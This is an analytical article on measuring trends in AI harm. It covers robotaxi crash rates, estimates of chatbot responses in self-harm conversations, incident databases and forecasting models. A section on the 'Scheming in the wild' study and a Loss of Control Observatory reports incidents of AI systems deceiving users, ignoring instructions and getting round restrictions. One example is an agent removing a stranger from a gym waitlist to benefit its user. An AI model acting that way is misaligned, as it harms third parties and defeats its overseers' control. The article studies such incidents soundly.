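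Crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag avoid this problem, because companies had to report them under both sets of rules. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* gives 13 airbag crashes in 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco through 2024, or 0.30 per million. Waymo's published rates and mileages for the same cities through 2025 imply about 36 crashes in 122 million miles. Subtracting the earlier figures leaves about 23 crashes in 78 million miles during 2025, again 0.30 per million. With so few crashes, the underlying rate could have halved or doubled, so a 42% fall is possible, but these figures show no sign of one.

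Newer data show a similar pattern. In the four cities covered by Waymo's figures for both December 2025 and June 2026, its cars drove about 92 million miles in the first half of 2026. Comparing the two sets of figures suggests that the cars had about 0.33 airbag crashes per million miles in those six months, up from 0.28 in all the years before, and about 0.59 injury crashes per million miles, down from 0.71. These differences could be due to chance, so serious Waymo crashes seem to be increasing mainly because the cars drive more.

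An average crash rate can also change when the share of miles driven in each city changes. Through June 2026, Waymo had 0.56 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.86 in Los Angeles. Expanding mainly in Phoenix would lower the company's average even if its cars became no safer.

Robotaxi crashes can increase while total road injuries fall. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on comparable streets, compared with 0.67 for its own cars. If robotaxi rides replace rides with human drivers, each additional mile raises the expected count of AI incidents but lowers the expected number of injuries. For this reason, Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating net harm, although their own calculation covers only crashes of automated vehicles.

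### Chatbots and self-harm

Nobody publishes the number of conversations about suicide or self-harm across all chatbots, so Mengesha and colleagues built their estimate in steps:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, which grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and assumed that 18% were in the United States.
2. They scaled this up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, which gave 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end.
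3. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation in any given week. This yields about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. They multiplied the conversations by the share of responses that fell short of what OpenAI wants. They put this share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

The result is 2.4 million harmful responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Exposure tripled while harm grew by a factor of about 1.7, so the harm rate fell from 60% to 33%, or to 0.56 of its earlier level. With uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the simulation assigns 58.6% to "Mitigating", 9.8% to "Escalating" and 31.6% to "unclassifiable".

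The fall in the harm rate comes entirely from step 4. The harm estimate is the number of conversations multiplied by the share of undesired responses, so dividing it by the number of conversations leaves that share. The user numbers, the traffic data and the 0.15% affect the harm rate only by setting each month's weight.

The shares in step 4 come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to provoke bad answers, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". It also counted as an error any response that did not fully comply with its guidelines, including some that neither encouraged suicidal thoughts nor failed to discourage them. The estimates of 2.4 and 4 million are therefore probably much higher than the actual number of harmful responses.

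The trend could still be right if the test exaggerates the problem equally in both years. OpenAI also estimated, from real conversations, that undesired responses about suicide and self-harm had become 65% less frequent than with the August version of GPT-5. This agrees well with the assumed drop from 20% to 8%, but it does not support the larger drop from 60% to 20%, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Clinicians who compared 630 responses to difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, whereas the assumed drop from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%.

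The assumption that other companies' chatbots improved at the same pace as ChatGPT is also doubtful, especially because ChatGPT's share of use was shrinking. The table shows the result under other assumptions. The calculations keep the paper's uncertainty factors and assume that use grew steadily through 2025.

| Assumption about 2025 | Harm rate | Total harm | Weight on "unclassifiable" |
|---|---|---|---|
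| All chatbots improved as in step 4 | × 0.56 | × 1.7 | 32% |
| Only ChatGPT improved as in step 4 | × 0.72 | × 2.2 | 57% |
| All chatbots improved by 52% in August | × 0.71 | × 2.1 | 56% |
| All chatbots improved by 52% in October | × 0.81 | × 2.4 | 72% |

The harm rate fell and total harm rose in every row. But "unclassifiable" becomes the most likely label in the last three rows, so the Mitigating classification depends on a particular interpretation of one company's tests.

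The simulation draws harm and exposure independently, but both estimates depend on the same user numbers. An error in those numbers would raise or lower both and largely cancel out of the harm rate. If the simulation instead drew the share of undesired responses, with an uncertainty that keeps the factor for total harm at 2, the weight on Mitigating would rise from 59% to about 80%. The independent draws therefore make the result look less certain than the paper's own assumptions imply. Neither version accounts for the possibility that OpenAI's test conversations are a poor guide to real ones.

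Mengesha and colleagues apply the 0.15%, an estimate from October 2025, to every month since January 2024, so the threefold growth in relevant conversations is just the growth in users. If people became more willing to confide in chatbots during those two years, exposure more than tripled. If long conversations with a chatbot can themselves bring on suicidal thoughts, some of the growth in exposure is also harm, but the method counts it only as opportunity for harm.

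Yearly totals also don't show when the change happened. Mengesha and colleagues warn that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period, and their input data include such a rise and fall. The July figures below are interpolated.

| Month | Weekly US users | Relevant conversations a week | Undesired share | Harmful responses a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 34 million | 51,000 | 60% | 31,000 |
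| July 2025 | about 160 million | 240,000 | 60% | 144,000 |
| December 2025 | 243 million | 365,000 | 8% | 29,000 |

On these assumptions, harm grew almost fivefold in a year and a half and then returned to its original level within months. Total harm rose by a factor of 1.7 between the two calendar years, but that figure doesn't show the drop, which someone deciding on safeguards in January 2026 would have wanted to know about.

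The incident databases hardly affect the result. AIID's entries set minimums so far below the estimates of 2.4 and 4 million that removing them would not visibly change the simulation. The two entries for 2024 are also too few to show a trend under the paper's own rule of three. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that incident data have little influence at current levels of reporting. In this case, their method largely replaces the incident count with usage data rather than correcting it.

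The usage data do suggest how much reporting may have changed. If the estimated growth in harm is right, the sixfold rise in AIID's matching entries means that entries per harmful response rose by a factor of 3.6, or 1.8 counting only entries about individual people. These estimates are loose because the individual entries mostly describe suicides and other severe outcomes, which may not have followed the same trend as undesired responses. The calculation also does not treat teenagers separately, although many of the best-known deaths involved them.

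### When biases cancel

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because stable biases cancel out, just as a constant reporting probability does not affect the growth rate of a recorded count. They explicitly assume a fixed measurement protocol.

Neither case fully meets that condition. NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in the middle of the second year. According to the paper, ChatGPT's share of chatbot use fell from around 80% to around 60%, so any error from applying ChatGPT's figures to other chatbots grew. OpenAI also warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones, which will make it harder to extend the calculation to 2026.

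### Harms without a usable denominator

Mengesha and colleagues could not classify any of the three other questions they tried. One was about data breaches that AI-enabled cyberattacks caused at large financial firms. Verizon's yearly breach reports, which mainly cover cases that its partners investigated, list 117 breaches at large financial firms in the first period and 50 in the second. For financial firms of all sizes, the number rose from 927 to 1,300. Firm size was unknown in most cases, so the drop among large firms may only reflect which cases Verizon's partners contributed.

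Exposure was even harder to measure, because it would have to include failed attacks. Attackers do not announce these, and firms often miss them or handle them internally. The researchers could estimate that there are 1,500 to 2,500 large financial firms worldwide, but that number does not show how often they are attacked.

Investment scams that use deepfakes present a similar problem. Investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but the FBI had not published such a figure before, so we can't tell whether it rose. An older estimate suggests that only 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Nobody knows how many people saw a deepfake scam and ignored it.

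Dividing the complaints by the 249 million American adults who use the internet would add no information. That number has been stable since 2023, so the rate would rise by about 50%, just as the complaints did. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that even a crude estimate of how many people scammers target would be more useful.

For deliberate misuse such as scams and cyberattacks, the number of victims is usually a better measure than the harm per attempt, even if attempts could be counted perfectly. Suppose AI lets scammers send ten times as many messages and the number of victims triples. The harm per message falls by 70%, so the trajectory is Mitigating, although three times as many people have lost money. More robotaxi miles or chatbot conversations can benefit the people who use them, which is a reason to accept some growth in total harm if the rate falls, but more scam messages benefit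 only the scammers.

The third question, about wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, does not involve deliberate misuse, but it also lacked a usable denominator. The researchers found six matching AIID entries for 2022 and six for 2024. The 2022 entries described six wrongful arrests, and the language model estimated that the 2024 entries described between 15 and 71. A list kept by the American Civil Liberties Union shows no such rise, with two documented cases in each year. No public source gives the number of searches by state and local police, who run most of them, so the researchers could only extrapolate the share of jurisdictions that use the technology from data that end in 2020.

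Mengesha and colleagues count "unclassifiable" as a finding because it shows which data are missing and who might have them. For example, financial regulators receive breach reports that the public never sees, and a disclosure rule could require police forces to publish how often they run facial recognition searches. Until such data are public, declining to classify is more honest than choosing a denominator just because it is available.

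## Checks that can separate a real increase from an artefact

Epidemiologists can often test whether an increase is real without knowing how many infections they have missed. They compare the recorded count with another measure that the suspected artefact would not affect, or would affect by a different amount. Most of these checks can also be tried on AI incidents, but only for a few kinds of harm.

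### Comparison with active surveillance

Better reporting can raise a passive count only while some diagnosed cases still go unreported, and an active system shows how many do. From 2011 to 2013 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran an active programme for legionellosis at ten sites. According to Moffa and colleagues, it implied an incidence similar to that in the passive national reports. Few diagnosed cases were still going unreported by then, so better reporting can hardly explain the large increase of 2016–2018.

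This check assumes that the active programme finds nearly every diagnosed case and that its sites resemble the rest of the country. It also tests only whether diagnosed cases reach the health authority. Both systems miss patients whose doctors never tested for *Legionella*, so their counts can match even if about nine in ten cases go unrecorded.

Nobody runs active surveillance of AI incidents in general by regularly asking hospitals, banks and AI companies for cases. For self-driving cars, compulsory crash reports can substitute for it. Abraham and colleagues compared AIID with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing automated vehicles on public roads. AIID had 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. The average reporting delay was 170 days, and AIID had no incidents for 57% of the months. Companies reported 537 crashes to NHTSA in 2024, though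 most were minor.

AIID averages 0.6 incidents a month, too few to show a trend in ordinary crashes even if the probability of reporting never changed. Abraham and colleagues concluded that no statistical model of such data was adequate for judging risk, and recommended that expert panels judge it using the models as an aid.

AIID's editors could instead search the same local newspapers with the same terms for every year since 2020, much as Atherton searched the Kosovo press, and compare the results by year. This would take fewer resources and hold editorial effort constant, but it would not control for changes in the newspapers' interest in AI.

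### Positive results as a share of tests

If doctors find more cases only because they test more people, the share of positive tests should stay level or fall. *Epidemiological and virological characteristics of seasonal influenza in the Western Pacific Region* (2017) gives both numbers for a period when testing grew quickly.

| Year | Specimens tested | Positive for influenza | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
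| 2011 | 217,975 | 24,382 | 11.2% |
| 2012 | 339,229 | 58,430 | 17.2% |
| 2013 | 456,918 | 42,251 | 9.2% |
| 2014 | 583,004 | 86,884 | 14.9% |
| 2015 | 652,124 | 81,554 | 12.5% |

Laboratories recorded 3.3 times as many influenza-positive specimens in 2015 as in 2011, but they also tested three times as many specimens in total. On a logarithmic scale, the extra testing accounts for about nine tenths of the increase. The rest is smaller than the usual variation from one influenza season to the next.

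The share of tests that are positive is a fair guide to changes in infection only if doctors keep testing the same kinds of people. In an invented example, a hospital tests 1,000 severely ill patients, 20% of whom are infected, and finds 200 cases. The next year it tests 1,000 severely ill patients and 1,000 with mild symptoms. Infection has become 50% more common in both groups, rising from 20% to 30% among the severely ill and from 5% to 7.5% among the others. The hospital now finds 375 cases in 2,000 tests, so the share has fallen from 20% to 18.8% although infection has increased by half.

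The opposite happens when tests run short and doctors save them for the sickest patients. The share then rises even if infection does not.

This complicates the legionellosis figures, in which the share of positive tests stayed at about 1.5% while doctors tested more pneumonia patients. Moffa and colleagues take this as a sign that testing drove part of the increase. But if the extra patients were less likely to have the disease, the share should have fallen unless the disease was also becoming more common. In the US veterans' health system, regions that used the urine test more often tended to have a lower share of positives. Some of the increase could therefore be real even though the share stayed level. Moffa and colleagues also found two analyses from outside the United States in which cases grew faster than tests, which is better evidence of a true increase.

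For AI incidents, the closest equivalent to a diagnostic test is an article that somebody has checked for an incident. AIID has no record of the articles that contributors read and passed over. AIM has a denominator, the AI-related events that its software sorts. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

That share is a weak check because most AI news does not come from checking for harm. Suppose AIM finds 300 incidents among 10,000 AI events in one month, and 600 among 30,000 a year later. The share falls from 3% to 2% while the number of incidents doubles. If the other additional events are about stock prices and new products, they lower the share without providing evidence about whether AI systems hurt more people.

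### Outcomes that are hard to miss

Counts of deaths and hospital admissions depend less on awareness than counts of mild cases do. If recorded cases rise while deaths stay level, better detection is a likely reason, unless treatment has improved or the disease has become milder. The Italian study of meningococcal disease used hospital records this way to assess how much of the growth in the national count came from better surveillance.

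The death of a chatbot user is hard to miss, but the chatbot's part in it may come to light only if relatives find the conversations and tell a lawyer or a journalist. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found six individual cases of self-harm or suicidal thoughts in AIID and three in AIM. The two searches used somewhat different filters, but the gap suggests that even serious cases can be missing from a database.

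Court rulings are public and based on evidence that has been tested, but they come late, and their number depends on how many people sue and how many cases settle. Mengesha and colleagues cite a CNN report from January 2026 that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health. A count of rulings would leave those cases out.

Crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag are the best candidates for checking whether an increase is real, because companies must report them and the reporting threshold has not changed. They are also the only AI-related outcome with both a long public record and a mileage estimate.

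Analysts could instead count only the AIID incidents that caused severe harm, using the severity filter in MIT's AI Incident Tracker. But the two experts in MIT's pilot study agreed only weakly on severity, and MIT warns that language models can cluster their ratings in a narrow band of the scale. If many ratings are close to the cut-off, small differences in how journalists describe an event will determine whether it is counted.

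### Asking the population

A survey can find people who never saw a doctor about an infection, or who never told anyone they had been cheated. For example, antibody studies of Lyme disease in Nova Scotia found that antibody prevalence rose from 1% to 1.6%.

Surveys need to be large to detect changes in rare events. For two surveys of *n* people each, with shares p₁ and p₂, the 95% margin of error for the difference is roughly:

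1.96 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n)

With 1,000 people in each survey, the margin of error for the difference between shares of 1% and 1.6% is about one percentage point, which is larger than the 0.6-point gap. Each survey would need about 2,700 people to reduce the margin to 0.6 points. The formula assumes that both surveys draw random samples and ask the same question.

Surveys would suit AI harms that victims notice, such as sexual deepfakes. They would suit scams less well, because a victim may not know whether the voice on the phone was cloned. They would miss an algorithm's role in a loan rejection if the applicant never learned that an algorithm made the decision.

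The surveys that Mengesha and colleagues cite mostly measure use. In December 2025, 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information, twice the share in 2024. Another survey found that 52% of US teenagers regularly used AI companions in spring 2025. These figures help estimate exposure, but measuring harm would require asking respondents what happened to them, using the same wording each year.

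### Capture–recapture

Two incomplete lists can give an estimate of how many events are on neither. Biologists developed the method for counting animals. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later see what share of a second catch carries the mark. With n₁ events on the first list, n₂ on the second and m on both, the estimated total is:

N ≈ n₁n₂ ÷ m

The share of the second list that also appears on the first, m ÷ n₂, estimates the share of all incidents that the first list contains.

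Suppose 1,000 AI incidents happen in a year, and one database records 300 of them while a second records 200. If the databases find incidents independently, 30% of the second list, or 60 incidents, will also be on the first. The formula then gives 300 × 200 ÷ 60 = 1,000, the correct total.

Now suppose that both databases rely on the news and that the press covers only 500 of the 1,000 incidents. The first database has 60% of the covered incidents and the second has 40%, so they share about 24%, or 120. The estimate drops to 500 because the other 500 incidents had no chance of appearing in either database.

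Unequal news coverage lowers the estimate further. If 100 of the 500 incidents are big enough stories that both databases record them all, and the first database records half of the other 400 and the second a quarter, the lists still contain 300 and 200 incidents. But they now share 150, so the estimate is 400.

AIID and AIM both depend on the news, so combining them would underestimate the total in this way. The trend would also be unreliable. If the press began to cover 700 of the 1,000 incidents instead of 500, the estimate would rise by 40% with no increase in harm, which is the artefact the check is supposed to detect.

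Missed matches have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. In the example with 120 shared incidents, software that recognised only 60 of them would double the estimate to 1,000, which is correct only by accident. AIM's duplicate entries would make the matching problem worse.

Lists from unrelated sources, such as court records and complaints to regulators, would be better, but they would need to use the same case definition and give enough detail to match individual events. Public sources on most AI harms do not meet these requirements.

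### A control series from X

Researchers can look for a control series instead of estimating the true total. This is a count that would rise with attention but not with the harm itself. The best attempt so far is *Scheming in the wild*, by three researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. They searched screenshots and shared chatbot conversations posted on X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 for cases in which AI systems deceived users, ignored instructions or got around restrictions.

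| Stage | Method | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Posts that mention AI, use a term for scheming or a word of shock or fear, and contain an image or a link to a chatbot conversation | 3,391,950 posts |
| First filter | A cheap language model discards clearly unrelated posts and keeps borderline ones | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6 rates the evidence from 0 to 9, and posts with at least 5 remain | 895 posts |
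| Deduplication | Software and reviewers group posts about the same event, and experiments drop out | 698 incidents |

The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts. Two human experts had an agreement score of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against their consensus. Claude was the most consistent of the nine models tested. The test is small, but it covers the decision that determines the count.

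They then compared the first 32 days with the last 32.

| | 12 October–12 November | 9 February–12 March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | × 4.9 |
| Posts that passed the first filter | 31,159 | 53,449 | × 1.7 |
| Posts combining AI and a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | × 1.3 |

If the increase came only from greater interest in misbehaving AI, the posts that passed the first filter should have grown about as fast as the incidents. Incidents grew by a factor of 4.9 and those posts by 1.7, which leaves a factor of 2.9 that general interest does not explain. Dividing by the growth in negative posts instead leaves a factor of 3.9. Statistical tests make chance a very unlikely explanation, but they cannot show what caused the increase.

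The correction may even be too large. A real incident can prompt hundreds of posts, some of which pass the first filter without describing a new case. These posts raise the control series, so dividing by it removes part of the true increase.

The remaining threefold rise could have come from greater use of AI agents, which act on a user's computer or accounts. They can cause incidents, such as deleting files, that a chatbot without such access cannot. OpenClaw, a free framework for running agents, and several new coding models came out during the five months. If the use of agents tripled, incidents would have tripled even if each agent misbehaved no more often than before. No public figure for agent use would settle this.

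Better screenshots could also raise the count without any extra incidents. The score measures how strong and credible the evidence is. Unusual behaviour with incomplete evidence gets a 4, and clear evidence of minor misbehaviour gets a 5, the minimum for inclusion. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored 5. If developers learned to include the whole exchange instead of a fragment, many posts would move from 4 to 5 and enter the count. The control series would not change, because those posts had already passed the first filter.

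Viral cases could also raise the count. The researchers checked 14 of them by hand so that each counted once, and incidents overall averaged only 1.3 qualifying posts, so repeated posts about the same event probably did not inflate the total much. But a famous case may teach people to recognise the behaviour and post their own examples. Deduplication rightly keeps these examples because each is a separate incident.

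The study's existing scores could help test these explanations. If posts scoring 3 and 4 had also grown about fivefold, the likely cause would be more agent use or a general habit of sharing agent transcripts. If only higher-scoring posts had grown, the remaining explanations would be better evidence and worse behaviour. To help distinguish between these, reviewers could compare how complete the screenshots were in October and in March.

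The paper does not claim that AI systems became more inclined to scheme. It lists more agents, heavier use and changes in reporting as other possible explanations for the increase, and says its method cannot reliably track such an inclination over time. It notes that technology professionals are overrepresented on X, that employers may forbid developers to share transcripts, and that some screenshots may be fake. Many incidents may be mistakes, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder because it misunderstood the instruction. Even a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced the action.

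Even so, the study gives better evidence of a real increase than the yearly totals. It applied one definition and one method throughout, covered a period too short for slow changes in editorial policy to matter, and measured attention in the same place it found the incidents. AIID had only a small fraction of these cases, so its totals are a poor measure of this kind of behaviour.

### The July 2026 record

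The think tank has continued the work as the Loss of Control Observatory. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reported more than 300 incidents for July, almost twice as many as in June. In one, an OpenClaw agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class to give its user the place.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the exact figures as 306 for July and 158 for June (*报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%*, 2026). The original study found 319 in the 32 days to 12 March, so July's total is lower and its daily rate is about the same.

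| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October–12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February–12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

The observatory found the most incidents in the 30 days to 7 August, when it counted 338, or 11.3 a day. The earlier peak, in March, was 10.5 a day, or about 315 in 30 days. If incidents occur independently, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 338 + 315, or about 26, so a difference of 23 incidents is within the range of chance.

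The rate rose fivefold by March, roughly halved by June and then returned to about its March level. The near-doubling in July looks dramatic because June was low. Steadily worsening AI behaviour would not produce this pattern by itself, but a succession of new models with different faults might, and so might waves of interest on X.

A change of method could also affect the numbers, but neither article mentions one. Eastern Eye gives the same definition of an incident as the original study and says the observatory still relies on posts on X. Neither article names the model that scored the July posts or gives the number of related posts, so readers cannot repeat the comparison that made the first study persuasive. Eastern Eye also reports that a growing proportion of incidents are rated more severe because of the degree of deception or disobedience involved. More posting alone would not easily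 explain this, but fuller evidence could, because the original scale combined strength of evidence with seriousness of behaviour.

### Which kinds of incident have grown

Another argument for a real increase is based on the mix of incidents. If counts had risen only because the press and AIID's editors paid more attention to AI, each kind of incident should have kept about the same share of the total.

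The mix of incidents in MIT's tracker has changed. The proportion involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose clearly every year from 2021 to 2025. Incidents involving systems that generate video, voices or images have increased sharply since 2022 and now make up around half of the total. The proportion that MIT attributes to a lack of capability or robustness, meaning that the system did not work well enough, has fallen.

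These figures rule out a uniform rise in the reporting probability as the whole explanation, but increased attention could still explain them, because a general increase in coverage would not affect all incidents equally. Suppose each of 20 journalists has a 1% chance of writing about a given small scam and a 10% chance of writing about a given robotaxi crash. If the number of journalists doubles to 40, the share of scams that get at least one article rises from 18% to 33%, and the share of crashes rises from 88% to 99%. Recorded scams grow by 82% and recorded crashes by 12%, even though the actual number of each stays the same.

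Deepfakes became a popular subject just as the tools for making them were spreading. A fake video of a politician is also easier to find and show to readers than a faulty hiring algorithm, which leaves little to share.

A category's share of incidents can fall while the number of incidents in it rises. Stanford's AI Index counted 362 incidents for 2025. If around half involved generated media, about 180 did not, which is more than the 149 incidents of all kinds now on record for 2023, so the growth is not confined to generated media.

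Another check is to look for a kind of incident that did not increase. AIID has six entries about wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors in both 2022 and 2024, while its total rose from about 98 to 233. If greater attention had raised all counts in proportion, there would have been about 14 such entries in 2024. But with only 12 entries across the two years, there is about an 11% chance of a result this flat even if the underlying rate of reports had grown as fast as the total. Wrongful arrests may also have been newsworthy enough in 2022 that the press already covered most known cases.

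The change in the mix makes a real increase in deepfake fraud more likely. Convincing voice and video generators became cheap in these years, and the growth is in the kind of incident they would be expected to increase. MIT advises readers to treat the patterns as indicative, because AIID depends on voluntary reports and the language model makes some mistakes. The mix alone cannot be used to estimate how much of the growth is real.

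### What mandatory reporting will add

Reports required by law could replace some of this indirect evidence. Mengesha and colleagues describe the reporting rules in the EU, California and New York, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) gives the deadlines for the two states.

| Law | Who must report | Start | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | August 2025 | Without undue delay |
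| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | August 2026 in the original timetable | 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier AI developers | January 2026 | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |

The start date for high-risk systems is less certain than the others because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone those rules. The Paypers also mentions a similar law in Illinois that takes effect at the start of 2027.

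The state laws will not show a general trend in AI harm. They cover so few companies, and require reports only of catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, that the yearly count may be too small to distinguish a change in danger from chance. The EU's rules cover many more systems, but Mengesha and colleagues say their definition of a "serious incident" leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

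A new reporting system also takes time to become a useful measure. Since 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required EU financial firms to report major computer incidents. EU supervisors counted 3,383 such incidents in 2025, an average of 282 a month and 0.18 per firm, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's summary of their first report. These figures give the EU a baseline and a denominator, both of which AI incident databases lack. But a single year can't show a trend, and a higher count in the second year could mean that more firms had learned what to report. The supervisors also caution that the number of incidents is not on its own a measure of risk.

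Outsiders will see little of the AI reports, because none of these laws requires the authorities to publish them. In the EU, reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities and those about general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office, so they will not all be in one place. However, SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to send the legislature an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

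Regulators could make trends visible without naming companies. They would need to publish the number of incidents by type and by the month they happened, the number of companies reporting, and some measure of how much people used the systems. NHTSA already publishes individual crash reports, but not the miles driven.

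## Forecasts fitted to incident counts

A forecast fitted to past counts extends their growth, whatever caused it. If better reporting caused part of the growth in AIID's counts, the forecast will project that part into the future too.

In 2025 a team of forecasters used a model of AIID's yearly counts to predict that AI incidents could increase 6 to 11 times within five years. Their model won a hackathon with more than 35 entries, hosted by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. The team published their code, so others can rerun the forecast and change its assumptions.

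### How the model works

The forecasters joined AIID's incidents to MIT's classifications and counted them by year. They then fitted a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, in which the expected number can grow by a constant percentage each year. Leaving out some smoothing terms, the model is:

ln(expected count in year t) = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − 2021)

Up to 2021 the last term is zero, and the expected count is multiplied each year by eᵇ. After 2021 the yearly multiplier is eᵇ⁺ᶜ. With b = 0.10 and c = 0.27, for example, annual growth would rise from 11% to 45%. The forecasters added the change in slope because they saw the counts rise markedly from around 2021.

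Four other choices affect the result:

- Recent years get more weight than older ones, so the forecast responds quickly if growth speeds up.
- A year-to-date adjustment turns a part-year count into a full-year estimate. If half of a year's incidents normally fall in the first six months, the model doubles the June count.
- A rule against declines removes dips. It uses isotonic regression, which replaces any fall in a series with a level stretch.
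- Random simulations produce a range around the central forecast. A Poisson count with an expected value of 302 has a standard deviation of only about 17, because the distribution assumes that incidents are independent. The simulations allow more variation than that.

A second model divides each year's total among MIT's seven risk domains, such as misinformation and malicious misuse. It gives extra weight to domains that have recently surged.

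| Year | Median forecast | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 302 | |
| 2026 | 438 | 45% |
| 2027 | 628 | 43% |
| 2028 | 907 | 44% |
| 2029 | 1,318 | 45% |
| 2030 | 1,902 | 44% |

The 90% prediction interval for 2030 runs from about 1,250 to 2,500 incidents.

### The "6–11×" headline

The forecasters got "6–11×" by dividing both ends of the interval by 215. They describe 215 as the figure for 2025 after the year-to-date adjustment, but it is also their total for 2024, and their median for 2025 is 302. If 215 is the 2024 total, the increase takes six years, not five.

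| Number of incidents to divide by | Low end (1,250) | Median (1,902) | High end (2,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 215, the team's 2024 total | 5.8 | 8.8 | 11.6 |
| 302, the model's median for 2025 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 8.3 |
| 362, the AI Index count for 2025 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 6.9 |

A five-year forecast that starts in 2025 should use the second row, which gives an increase of about four to eight times. The third row mixes two versions of the data, so it is only a rough check.

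The forecasters call the two ends of the interval the best case and the worst case, but a result has a 10% chance of falling outside a 90% interval even if the model is right.

The interval is also narrow for a forecast so far ahead. Its ends correspond to average growth of 33% and 53% a year from a starting count of 302. If growth slowed to 20% a year, there would be about 750 incidents in 2030, far below the low end.

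### How the forecast has done so far

The model's median forecast for 2025 was 17% below the AIID count of 362 that Stanford HAI later reported. AIID added more incidents from 2025 in May–July 2026, which raised the count to about 403 and the shortfall to 25%.

Part of the gap comes from the data, since the forecasters' data set had 215 incidents for 2024 and the AI Index had 233. If their method of preparing the data left out the same share of incidents in 2025, that year's count would fall from 362 to 334, and the forecast would be only 10% too low. The forecasters did not specify which count, taken on which date, the forecast should be judged against, so the error could be anywhere from 10% to 25%.

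Atherton's roundups and the incident numbers on AIID's front page allow a rough estimate of how many 2026 incidents the database already holds.

| Period of entry | New entries | Dated 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 | 13 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 | about 67 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 | 91 |
| August–mid-November 2026 | 210 | about 129 |
| Total | 575 | about 300 |

The 13 and the 91 come from the dates that Atherton lists. For February–April, the estimate extrapolates from the first 26 incidents in Atherton's roundup, 16 of which are dated 2026. The result may be too high, because several later entries in the roundup are older cases from his searches of the Balkan press. For the last period, the estimate applies the May–July share of 2026 incidents to the 210 incident numbers that the AI Incident Database had added by mid-November. This result may be too low, since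 more of 2026 had passed by then. If all 210 were from 2026, the total would be about 380.

If AIID adds two entries a day, it would have about 150 more by the end of January 2027. Its first count for 2026 would then be between 400 and 530, depending on how many of the new entries are from 2026. The forecast of 438 could therefore be close. But 438 would be only 21% more than the 362 first counted for 2025, and the model projects 45% growth, so an accurate total for 2026 would not show that the growth rate was right.

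The forecasts for individual risk domains have been less accurate. The model predicted that misinformation would rise from 40 incidents in 2024 to 64 in 2025, and discrimination and toxicity from 26 to 37, but Booth reported that both fell. In the forecasters' table for 2025, malicious misuse drops from 83 to 76, even though they expected it to become by far the largest domain, and socioeconomic and environmental harms jump from 4 to 20. This is probably because the model blends its estimated shares with historical averages and with an equal split among the seven domains, which lowers the forecasts for large domains and raises them for small ones.

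The actual number of misuse cases was probably much higher than 76. TechRound, reporting on the Cybernews analysis, counted 179 deepfake cases among the 346 incidents then on record for 2025. Not all of the deepfake cases belong in the misuse category, but they outnumber the model's forecasts for misuse and misinformation combined.

The forecasters recommend that policy focus on misuse, misinformation and AI system safety failures, which they describe as the fastest-growing domains. But in their median forecasts, harms from human–computer interaction, such as overreliance on AI, grow 6.3 times between 2025 and 2030, while system safety failures grow 4.9 times.

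### What the backtests show

The forecasters tested the model on past years. For 2022, they fitted it to data up to 2021 and compared its forecast with the recorded total. They did the same for 2023 and 2024, and switched off the year-to-date adjustment for all three tests.

The model's forecasts were too low each time, by an average of 15.7 incidents. A simple baseline, which scales the average of the last three years by recent growth, missed by an average of 26.4. The baseline was closer in 2022 and 2023, but the model was much closer in 2024, when it predicted 204 incidents and the baseline predicted 160. The forecasters acknowledge this and argue that accuracy matters most when counts are rising fast. That is reasonable, but the case for their model over the baseline still depends on a single year.

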